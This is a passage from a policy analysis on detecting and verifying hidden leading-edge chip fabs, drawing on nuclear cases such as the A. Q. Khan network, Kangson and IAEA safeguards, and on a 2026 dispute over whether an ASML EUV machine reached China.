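Nearly all the electricity a site uses ends up as heat. Spread over one 120 m pixel (14,400 m²), the reference plant's heat would amount to 2 to 14 W/m². Sunlight at noon delivers about 1,000 W/m², so the plant would be lost in ordinary variation. The small fab would give off 400 to 1,000 W/m². Cooling towers would carry much of that away as water vapour, making the ground look cooler than these figures suggest, but even with these coarse sensors an analyst would have a reasonable chance of noticing a warm spot. It would show that the site used a lot of energy, but not what the energy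 was used for.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliably detecting data centres by satellite at 10 MW, which is in the middle of the small fab's range. A monitor therefore could not rely on heat or cooling equipment alone to detect a fab of this size.

Electricity records would be more useful for finding a fab in countries that use less power. China used close to 10 trillion kWh in 2024, an average of about 1,100 GW, so a 10 MW fab would account for less than one part in 100,000 of its consumption. In North Korea, where average consumption is probably around 3 GW, the same fab would account for about one part in 300. But the states most likely to succeed in running a leading-edge fab have large industrial economies, where a 10 MW factory is unremarkable. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

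An agreement could make the analyst's work easier. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or use deliberate concealment. A similar rule for chip factories would make hiding one a violation in itself. An agreement could also require states to list every industrial site that uses more than a few megawatts and has a large cleanroom. Analysts could then concentrate on sites missing from the list.

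### Underground, or inside another factory

Floor area alone does not rule out an underground fab. At Natanz, Iran built two underground halls meant to hold 50,000 centrifuges, according to NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*. At 1 m² each, the centrifuges would cover almost as much floor as the cleanroom in one phase of Fab 18, and several times as much as the small line needs.

Vibration does not rule out an underground fab either. Engineers grade floors for sensitive equipment by how fast the floors vibrate. The strictest standard criterion, VC-E, allows about 3 micrometres per second, while people begin to feel vibration at around 100. Traffic and wind shake a building at the surface more than one set into the ground, which is why IBM and ETH Zurich put their most sensitive nanotechnology laboratories 8 m underground. A fab's own pumps and fans would still cause vibration, as they do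 at the surface.

Cleanrooms can also work deep underground. SNOLAB, a Canadian physics laboratory, keeps about 5,000 m² of clean space 2 km down in a working nickel mine. That area is within the range for the small line, but SNOLAB houses particle detectors, which don't use the gases and acids that chipmaking tools do.

Air handling and gas supply are harder to hide. In a fab, fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and through the perforated floor, at around a third of a metre per second in the cleanest areas. Over 5,000 m², that would come to about 1,700 m³ per second. Most of this air recirculates, but the air that has passed through process tools carries acids, solvents and toxic gases, so the fab has to treat it, discharge it and draw in fresh air to replace it. The site also has to get rid of 6 to 14 MW of heat, while Fordow's centrifuges would give off well under a megawatt.

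These requirements don't make an underground fab physically impossible, but they mean it would need much more surface equipment than Fordow did, including air intakes, exhaust stacks, gas storage and some form of cooling. No leading-edge fab is known to operate underground, so nobody has shown that these systems would work together well enough underground to produce good chips.

A leading-edge line would be harder to detect inside an existing factory. Fabs that make older chips already have clean air, pure water, gas deliveries and steady floors. Display panel factories have many of the same systems, and their cleanrooms can be as large as those of the biggest fabs. Adding a line to such a building might change little that a satellite could photograph, so imagery is weak evidence here. The extra power use would be hard to distinguish from normal variation at a site already using 100 MW.

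### From "large" to "found"

Iraq's enrichment site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, is the clearest evidence that a monitor might not recognise a large site. Iraq built it to enrich uranium in calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States used calutrons in the Second World War, then abandoned them because they consumed so much electricity. Iraq chose them because the method was relatively simple and it could buy the magnet material without running into export controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) also attributes the choice to available knowledge and technology, despite the method's poor efficiency.

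Tarmiya had large buildings and a power supply on the scale of a commercial fab's. Coalition aircraft bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for. David Kay, who led inspection teams in Iraq that year, later explained that analysts had missed it because it had no security fence of its own and no visible source of power. The site lay inside a large military zone, and an underground cable connected it to a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. Its purpose became clear after the war, when a defector described the programme and inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts.

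Analysts today have far more images than their predecessors did in 1990, and they would be more likely to trace a large power supply to the buildings it served. The earlier analysts had poor pictures, but they also weren't looking for calutrons, because few people expected any state to revive a method that the United States had given up decades earlier. Analysts who assume that a hidden fab must resemble TSMC's could make the same mistake.

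Natanz was also large, and the public learned of it in 2002 from an Iranian exile group. Habib takes this as evidence that satellite images are not enough by themselves, because analysts first need other information about roughly where to look.

Kangson, near Pyongyang, shows how long doubt can last even after analysts have found a building. In 2018 the journalist Ankit Panda and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images to identify the site as a probable enrichment plant. North Korea had built it in the early 2000s, above ground and close to a main road. The main hall measures about 110 m by 50 m, roughly the size of the small fab's cleanroom.

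Others disagreed. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued in 2020 that the site lacked features he would expect of an enrichment plant and was more likely to make centrifuge parts. Both sides had much the same images, and better ones would probably not have settled the argument.

In September 2024, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges, which largely settled whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. That November, the IAEA said the equipment shown was consistent with the structure of Kangson's main building and a newly built annex. By June 2025, its director general, Rafael Grossi, described Kangson as an operating enrichment plant. The identification was widely accepted going into 2026, but the agency's inspectors had not confirmed it on the ground because North Korea expelled them in 2009.

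A fab of the same size would probably have been easier to identify than Kangson. It would have needed perhaps a hundred times as much power, as well as gas storage, exhaust treatment and a supply of very pure water, and analysts could have checked for each of these. But they would still have needed a reason to examine that building among thousands of others.

People supplied the crucial information about Natanz and Tarmiya, and a hidden fab would have many more potential informants. A few dozen technicians can run the reference plant, whereas the small fab would employ hundreds of specialists, many of whom would have to come from existing chip companies. Wasil and colleagues suggest regularly interviewing employees to reach potential whistleblowers. Asking engineers at declared fabs about colleagues who left for unexplained jobs might reveal a hidden line sooner than searching for the building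 from above.

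## Track the parts: what the centrifuge smuggling networks showed

A hidden site needs equipment before it can run, so its purchases may reveal it earlier than satellites or defectors could. The fullest public record of this comes from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who built up Pakistan's enrichment programme and then sold the technology to other states. Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that he bought and sold for more than two decades before governments stopped him.

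### One network and its four customers

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a company involved with an enrichment plant in the Netherlands, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. India's 1974 nuclear test had made the work urgent. Pakistan's industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan bought them abroad through middlemen, many of them European engineers and traders. In a 1999 interview described by exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade, he said the programme had depended mainly on offshore front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore.

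Khan later used the same contacts to sell. The table shows what the network supplied, based on Albright and Hinderstein and, for Libya, on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Laufer warns in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) that the full extent of Khan's dealings is unknown, so the table may be incomplete.

| Customer | Known dealings | Main goods |
|---|---|---|
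| Pakistan | from the 1970s | parts, materials and equipment from foreign companies |
| Iran | from 1987 | centrifuge technology, then about 500 machines in the mid-1990s |
| North Korea | 1990s and early 2000s | probably designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers |
| Libya | first contact in 1984, main deliveries 1997–2003 | 20 assembled machines, parts for 200 more, and many parts for an order of 10,000 newer ones |

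Some of these deals were quite simple. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organised much of the trade, told Malaysian police he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. Iran paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004).

Libya's order was far more ambitious. Khan's network offered technical help and a complete plant able to make enough HEU for about ten weapons a year. A centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so 10,000 machines required about a million parts. According to the IAEA, the network used suppliers in 13 countries.

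### How the parts reached Libya

Albright and Hinderstein describe about half a dozen key workshops across Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies. A South African company, Tradefin, built the equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and taking it out. Libyans were to make parts themselves at a workshop in Libya, using machines that came mainly from or through Spain and Italy.

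About 15% of the components came from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told the company it was making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He also placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, there as a consultant. Tinner collected the drawings whenever a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

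The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what the parts were for. They may have been generous because they were investigating a domestic company, but Albright and Hinderstein also write that the owners seemed unaware. Other suppliers knew or guessed, and Meyer, who ran Tradefin, admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

Most of the goods passed through Dubai. Workshops sent them there with false end-user certificates, documents in which a buyer states who will use an item and for what. Network members then repackaged the goods and sent them on to Libya. Police found papers for SCOPE's shipments to Dubai but none for any exports to Libya. An official who checked only SCOPE's sales would have seen a Malaysian engineering company supplying a trading company in the Gulf.

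### How governments found it

Governments had several early leads. By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. In 1990 Khan offered to help Iraq, whose officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. IAEA inspectors discovered the offer in the mid-1990s. Albright and Hinderstein blame the United States and its allies for failing to act on such evidence, and say this was partly because they put other priorities first.

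By 2000, American intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network. The CIA and the National Security Agency, which listened to Khan's communications, successfully resisted shutting the network down for years because they feared losing their sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told the newspaper.

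The CIA also penetrated SCOPE, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a press account. In a Swiss television interview in 2009, Tinner said he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment to Libya. Satellites followed the cargo from Malaysia to Dubai, where workers moved it onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 the ship diverted to Taranto in Italy, and officials removed five containers.

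The Malaysian police list nine kinds of component from those containers, totaling about 25,400 pieces. That was about 2.5% of the million parts Libya's order required. The searchers had a lot of intelligence but still missed centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship, which continued to Libya. Tahir told police that he had sent Libya another consignment two weeks later.

Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over the equipment. Pakistan detained Khan early in 2004, and he confessed to sales to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The seizure also led investigators to the South African equipment, which could have served 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Libya at first said its dealings with Khan began in the 1990s. It changed the date of first contact to 1984 only after members of the network gave the IAEA a different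 account, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

The operation stopped Libya before it had produced any enriched uranium. It came too late to stop the transfers to Iran. A monitor who measures warning time from the first good lead has to subtract the years that governments spend watching the network before they act.

### Why the parts were so hard to track

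The parts were small and fairly easy to ship. Albright and Hinderstein's figures imply that the reference plant would need about 1,000 of the newer Pakistani machines or 2,000 of the older ones. That comes to 100,000 to 200,000 components, which would fill only 20 to 40 shipping containers if they took up as much space as the seized parts. A buyer could ship those through several ports over several years.

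Many of the parts also looked ordinary. SCOPE made its components from 300 tonnes of aluminium bought from a German company's Singapore subsidiary, and no export control applied to that material. Malaysian nuclear experts studied photographs of the seized components and could not say with confidence that they were for a centrifuge. Similar parts are used in the oil and water industries. The experts thought they needed to know about the smuggling network before drawing conclusions from the parts.

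An analyst could easily misread an order for aluminium tubes in either direction. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had ordered tubes for centrifuges, but the tubes were for rockets. North Korea also ordered aluminium tubes, and samples it later gave the United States carried traces of HEU. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* counts the North Korean order as a good warning sign and the Iraqi order as a bad one.

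There were too many possible makers to watch. Malaysia had weak export controls and was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. South Africa and Turkey were members, but this helped the network because companies there could import goods from other members with almost no checks on the final use.

The network could also move production from one workshop to another by sending the drawings. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to copy and distribute. But drawings were not always enough. Tradefin tried to make rotors, the fast-spinning part of the centrifuge, and failed. Libya received large quantities of components for its newer machines but no rotating parts. A monitor with limited staff would therefore learn more by following the few difficult components than by following all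 hundred.

### Can a state avoid buying parts?

Tracking purchases works only if a programme has to buy things that can be tracked. Kemp argues that states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. He has in mind designs from the 1960s, which are poor by commercial standards but good enough for a weapons programme. Ordinary manufacturing tools have improved greatly since then.

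Kemp's evidence is mostly historical. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concludes that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries built their enrichment facilities without outside help. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

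Concern about the spread of centrifuge technology predates the Khan network. In 1960 staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended controls on centrifuge exports and secrecy about the technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. They recognised that secrecy could limit the spread of only the latest advances.

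Kemp does not want to abolish controls. In his view, as summarised by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, controls force states to develop machines themselves and spend time fixing problems. They can also keep the best centrifuges out of reach. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed partly because of weak institutions, and Kemp accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse. But he thinks lasting protection has to come from changing states' reasons for wanting weapons.

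Montgomery replies that trade in centrifuge technology slowed its buyers down and made them easier to catch. Khan's plans were incomplete and came without the designers' practical knowledge. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown designs took an average of two. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties. Because the customers used the same parts, knowledge of one programme helped intelligence agencies recognise another, and later helped the sabotage of Iran's plant.

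The comparison of six years with two also supports Kemp, since it suggests that a state might do better to start with a simple machine of its own. Pakistan, Iran and Libya chose to buy anyway, and their purchases created the evidence that exposed them. A monitor can reasonably hope that some future states will also choose what looks like a shortcut, but should not rely on all of them doing so. Albright and Hinderstein put more weight on outside help than Montgomery does, and think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. If they are right, the purchases that exposed Iran also gave it the ability to enrich uranium, and the disputed part of Kemp's case is how many states could develop centrifuges without help.

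North Korea is the hardest case for anyone relying on tracking purchases. In 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a nuclear analyst, found signs in North Korean publications that the country was learning to make essential centrifuge parts at home. The Press Herald reported that, if so, outsiders would have no imports to follow. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, disputed the finding and pointed to support from China, according to DefenceTalk's *US think tank disputes North Korea nuclear progress report*.

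Later evidence did not settle the matter. Heinonen (2020) describes further purchases identified by the end of 2010 and in early 2016, but reports no evidence that North Korea bought the special steel for the rotors of its newer machines. It may have made the steel itself or bought it undetected, and a monitor could not tell which.

### Iran's legal buying route

A monitor can also give a state a legal way to buy sensitive goods, so that any purchase outside it is a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), created such a route, called the procurement channel. It covered dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, as well as goods made specifically for nuclear use. States could add other items they thought might help Iran break the deal.

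The exporting state submitted a proposal, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed it within a fixed time. The group then sent a recommendation to the UN Security Council, which made the final decision, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The channel was due to last ten years.

This arrangement solves one of the problems Khan's customers exploited. An investigator who finds an unapproved machine tool doesn't have to prove it was meant for centrifuges, because buying it without approval already breaks the rules. Approved sales also give investigators a record of what the state has and where it should be.

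The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel handled little trade. By about mid-2017, states had submitted only 16 proposals, about one a month since the deal took effect. About two-thirds came from Germany, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. The goods included machine tools, carbon fibre and a precision measuring machine. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) lists 13 proposals, of which the working group recommended eight for approval.

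The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The other members kept the channel open, but the working group reviewed no new proposals in the period covered by a report to the UN Security Council (2019). By the time of a later report to the UN Security Council (2025), the group had held 99 meetings and had no proposals under review. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025 and ended the channel a few weeks before it was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

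The channel is a sound model for rules on buying, but its history shows that a monitor's approval is not enough to keep legal trade going. Exporters also need to be confident they can ship the goods and get paid without facing another government's sanctions. Once exporters stopped using the channel, monitors could not tell from its empty records whether a country had stopped buying or was buying elsewhere.

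### When tracking parts reveals a programme

Baker's hypothetical verification system, which is not a policy proposal, includes accounting for chipmaking machines and monitoring purchases at the suppliers. The centrifuge cases suggest ten conditions for judging whether such a system would reveal a hidden programme. An analyst should first check whether the state can make an adequate version of an item at home, because it could then escape the system. Few centrifuge parts met most of the other conditions, and intelligence from inside the network had to make up for much of what the export controls missed.

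1. The state has to buy the item, or a vital part of it, from abroad.
2. There are few makers, and the monitor knows who they are and can see their sales records.
3. Few buyers have an innocent use for the item, so an unfamiliar customer attracts attention.
4. Inspectors can recognise the item and match it to a particular sale, even after someone has resold it or taken it apart.
5. A competent workshop could not copy it from drawings.
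6. The buyer continues to need the maker for spare parts, repairs or software, so that a purchase made before monitoring began can still come to light.
7. Countries that make subcomponents or handle shipments enforce the rules as well as the country where the final maker is based.
8. Enough legal trade goes through an approved route for a purchase outside it to stand out.
9. The monitor has sources among suppliers, middlemen or staff who can connect sales that look harmless separately.
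10. Governments are willing to act on a lead early enough to matter, even if doing so exposes a source.

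## Track the lithography machines, and the 2026 dispute over one in China

EUV lithography machines are among the easiest industrial products to track because only ASML makes them, a few hundred exist, and each needs regular servicing by the company's engineers. They meet most of the conditions for tracking that centrifuge parts did not. But when the US commerce secretary suggested in 2026 that one had reached China, nobody outside ASML and its customers could check the company's denial.

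### The machine as something to track

In a document prepared after a meeting in April 2026, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 taken out of service, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Outsiders can roughly check the total of 340, but not where the machines are. ASML's annual reports record about 300 EUV sales from 2018 to 2025, and machines sold before 2018 and in early 2026 could plausibly account for the other 40.

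The number of EUV machines in use is growing quickly. *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) reports 48 shipments in 2025 and a target of more than 60 in 2026 and about 80 in 2027. At that rate, around 350 machines would be in use by the end of 2026.

An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Its parts travel in several Boeing 747s (Silicon Canals, *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*). Size alone is weak protection against smuggling, though people often cite it as proof that nobody could smuggle a machine. A common estimate is that one machine fills about 40 freight containers. The centrifuge parts for the reference plant would fill 20 to 40, and the Khan network shipped parts for much larger orders.

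ASML's continuing involvement with its machines is better protection. Its engineers spend months installing and calibrating each one. The machine produces EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin gradually dirties a nearby mirror, so parts need regular cleaning and replacement. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles a support engineer who plans this maintenance and continuously monitors the equipment's condition on dashboards.

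This dependence would hurt a commercial fab more than a small hidden one, because the reference fab could finish a year's work even if its machine were broken most of the time. But the operators would first have to get the machine running accurately, and that might be the hardest step without ASML's help.

The table applies the ten conditions from the centrifuge cases.

| Condition | How far an EUV machine meets it |
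|---|---|
| The state must buy abroad | Met for now; no other country has a machine of its own in production |
| Few known makers, with visible sales records | One maker, but outsiders cannot see its detailed records |
| Few innocent buyers | Met; a handful of chipmakers buy nearly all of them |
| Inspectors can recognise it and match it to a sale | Met for a whole machine, less so for its parts |
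| A workshop could not copy it from drawings | Met |
| The buyer keeps needing the maker | Met, though a small fab could tolerate long breakdowns |
| Countries enforce the rules equally well | Partly met; suppliers are spread over several countries |
| Legal trade goes through an approved route | Met; exports need a licence, and China has never received a machine legally |
| The monitor has sources inside the trade | Not publicly known |
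| Governments act on leads early | Doubtful after the events of 2026 |

### What else a leading-edge fab has to buy

Equipment usually accounts for 70% to 80% of the cost of a new leading-edge fab, so monitoring tool sales covers most of the spending. Several other tools and materials come from almost as few suppliers as EUV machines do.

| Item | Main suppliers | When a fab buys it |
|---|---|---|
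| Machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV | Tokyo Electron, nearly all | At the start, then parts and service |
| Wafer inspection and measurement tools | KLA, over half the market | At the start, then parts and service |
| Tools that inspect masks with EUV light | Lasertec | At the start, then parts and service |
| Blank EUV masks | Hoya and AGC | For every new chip design |
| EUV photoresist | Mainly four Japanese companies | Every few months, because it spoils |
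| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | As long as production continues |

A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A fab has to keep buying both, so these purchases could expose a site whose machines had escaped notice years earlier.

But the amounts would be small. A chip with 14 EUV layers needs 14 EUV masks, plus spares. At a few millilitres of photoresist per exposure, the reference fab would use a few hundred litres a year at most. A large chipmaker's ordinary orders could easily hide that much, so a monitor would have to check what known customers did with their supplies as well as look for unfamiliar buyers.

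The need for these suppliers is further evidence that a state could not equip a leading-edge fab without outside help. But that help might go unnoticed, because each supplier sees only its own sales. A mask-maker may have no reason to suspect an order until someone compares it with the orders for photoresist and spare parts.

### The accusation and the denial

Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised the matter with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings. The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, under American pressure.

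ASML answered that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". It had already shared the document it prepared after the April meeting with American officials, under a title denying any sign of its EUV machines in China. In it, according to TechSpot, ASML said that it could automatically detect any loss of connection to a machine and that customers could not move one without its involvement.

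Several senior American officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith. They said they had evidence that the company had shipped specialised transport equipment and other EUV-related components to China. They refused to show the evidence because it was sensitive, and they did not say they had proof that a complete machine was there. The Commerce Department declined to comment, according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026).

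Based on the public statements, both sides could be partly right. ASML's denial about components covers only equipment that it shipped itself and that was specially designed for EUV. The denial might not cover a part that also fits an older DUV machine, or a part sold by one of ASML's suppliers. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought components could have arrived through suppliers or other third parties, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. Others suspected that the real American concern was ASML's DUV sales to China, most of which are legal. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

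The circumstantial evidence favours ASML, at least on the question of a complete machine. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea of a complete machine in China, given its weight and the help it needs to run. ASML also had a strong commercial reason not to break the ban. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) reports that the company expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales to China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Loizos some weeks before the story broke that every machine was either with a monitored customer or had been dismantled and returned, and that the company keeps its staff in China away from EUV technology.

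But Fouquet was describing his own company's controls, and ASML had much to lose if they had failed. The accuser also had interests. The Commerce Department had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing light sources for EUV machines. Some European officials suspected that Washington wanted to push ASML to move more of its business to the United States.

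The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so it was the obvious body to investigate. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist on 2 July that it was not investigating at that point. An internal foreign ministry memo written the next day, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), described the Bloomberg article as passing on rumours. In written answers to parliament dated 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Sjoerdsma reported no enforcement action and refused to say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

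No public evidence had settled the dispute by early December. Attention had moved to the MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress from both parties introduced in April. It would stop sales of certain DUV machines to China and restrict servicing, spare parts and software for those already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States could apply its own rules to their companies.

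The Dutch government considers this reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In late November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and that the EU might consider countermeasures if it passed (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In early December, when the bill was still only a proposal, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

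This dispute matters for monitoring because the United States held whatever evidence existed, while the Netherlands had the legal authority to examine ASML's records. If the two governments distrust each other's motives, a good lead may not be investigated. In nuclear cases, a government can give the IAEA information about a suspected site, and the agency can then ask the state concerned for an explanation or for access. No neutral body had that role for chip tools, so Lutnick went directly to the company he suspected.

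### How people have got around tool controls

Court cases and official findings show several ways around the controls, but none of the well-known cases involved a complete EUV machine. In February 2026 Applied Materials, one of the largest American toolmakers, agreed to pay the US Commerce Department about $252 million. The department had accused it of shipping equipment without the required licences in 2021 and 2022, through its South Korean subsidiary, to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

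That case is a problem for any system that relies on makers to report on themselves, because the company accused of breaking the rules also kept the sales records. The penalty came about four years after the shipments, and a hidden fab could have started production in that time.

Some buyers have used intermediaries, much as Khan's customers did. In 2024 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a front company to buy a wafer-cutting machine for a Chinese firm on an American export blacklist. That machine was much simpler than a lithography machine, and its maker would have had little reason to track it after delivery.

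A register of machines would not have revealed two other cases, which involved knowledge. In 2018 an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets, mostly about software for preparing chip patterns. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia in breach of sanctions.

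A US House committee reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from five leading toolmakers in a single year, largely legally, and blamed gaps between American and allied rules. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* also reports a grey market in China for upgrades to older DUV machines. If so, controlling sales of new machines is not enough, because a state can use parts to improve the machines it already owns.

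### What would settle a claim like Lutnick's

Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by drawing up a balance. For a given period, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The whole history of EUV machines can be treated as one accounting period that starts with no machines. ASML reports making 340, of which 26 have been taken out of service and 314 are in use. That leaves none unaccounted for, but every number came from ASML. Nuclear operators also keep their own books, but IAEA inspectors count and weigh the material themselves. They compare the books with reports on material entering and leaving the country, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits.

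Lithography machines should be easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted exactly, while an enrichment plant's measurements always have some error. The usual standard allows an uncertainty of about 0.2% of the material the plant handles. At a plant that processes 3,000 tonnes of uranium a year, that is 6 tonnes, enough natural uranium to feed the reference plant for a year.

The monitor would start with a register of each machine's serial number, owner and location. The register would also have to cover the parts that are hardest to make. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and components from suppliers and reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory, according to its *Strategic report*. A machine's parts can therefore change over its life, and someone might eventually assemble a working machine from spares. The register would be more reliable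 if suppliers of the mirrors and lasers reported their deliveries directly to the monitor, which could then compare their figures with ASML's.

Inspectors would then have to visit the machines, which are at perhaps two or three dozen sites, most of them owned by a few large chipmakers. One team spending two days at each site could count them all in well under 100 working days. By comparison, IAEA inspectors spend more than 10,000 days a year in the field. The count would not require access to China, because finding a machine in Taiwan or South Korea would show that it is not in Shenzhen.

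Remote service records could cover the time between visits. ASML already receives them, so the main technical task would be to give the monitor a copy that neither ASML nor the customer could alter. Chipmakers would object to revealing how many wafers they process, but the monitor would need to know only that a particular machine was connected and had not moved. Connections can fail for ordinary reasons, so a gap in the record would justify a visit but not an accusation. If inspectors could visit within days, they might discover that a machine was missing before anyone had reassembled it.

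Service records can't be used to track machines that no longer run. Loizos reports that Fouquet said dismantled machines went back to ASML, and a monitor would want to verify what happened to all 26. The IAEA keeps accounting for nuclear material until nobody could practically recover it. Under a similar rule for EUV machines, a monitor would track the main parts until they were destroyed or installed in another registered machine. Resales also need to be tracked, because about 95% of all the lithography systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell machines they no longer need. Few EUV machines have reached that stage, so it would be easy to require approval for resales now, before a large second-hand market develops.

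In 2026, these checks could have shown, without exposing any American source, whether a complete ASML machine was in China. Inspectors could have ruled this out by finding all 314 machines and tracing the other 26, while a missing machine would have made Lutnick's suspicion look much stronger. The claim about components would have been harder to resolve, because investigators would have needed a part number or shipping record to compare with the register. They would also have needed a way to tell ASML's parts from Chinese ones, since former ASML engineers have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen.

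The first entries in a new register would also depend on old sales records. The IAEA faced a harder version of this problem after South Africa accepted safeguards in 1991. Inspectors had to work through years of plant operating records to judge whether the country had declared all its HEU. ASML began shipping early EUV machines to chipmakers only in about 2010, and most of the buyers are still in business. Reconstructing the history of 340 machines should be manageable, but it will take longer each year as another 60 or 80 are added.

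## Sample for chemical and nuclear traces

Sales and service records can show that a machine is missing, but not what a factory has been making. Traces of material can sometimes show what it made. Nuclear inspectors get some of their best evidence from specks of uranium too small to see. A fab releases far more material than an enrichment plant does, but its traces reveal much less about its work.

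### From a cotton cloth to an enrichment level

Inspectors began taking swipe samples in the 1990s. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) describes how they could not make their usual measurements at a bombed nuclear site in Iraq, so they wiped surfaces with cotton cloths instead. The cloths picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed a good deal about the plant's past.

Swipe sampling is now routine. Technicians at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, pack each kit in a clean room because one stray particle could ruin a result. A kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and several bags. An inspector opens it only at the sampling location, wipes surfaces several times, and seals the swipes in two layers of bags. Before analysis, staff remove anything that identifies the country or site.

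The laboratory first screens each cloth with gamma and X-ray instruments, which detect elements and radioactive isotopes without damaging the cloth. The agency then sends samples to partner laboratories (there were 19 in 2016), along with some control samples to test the laboratories' accuracy.

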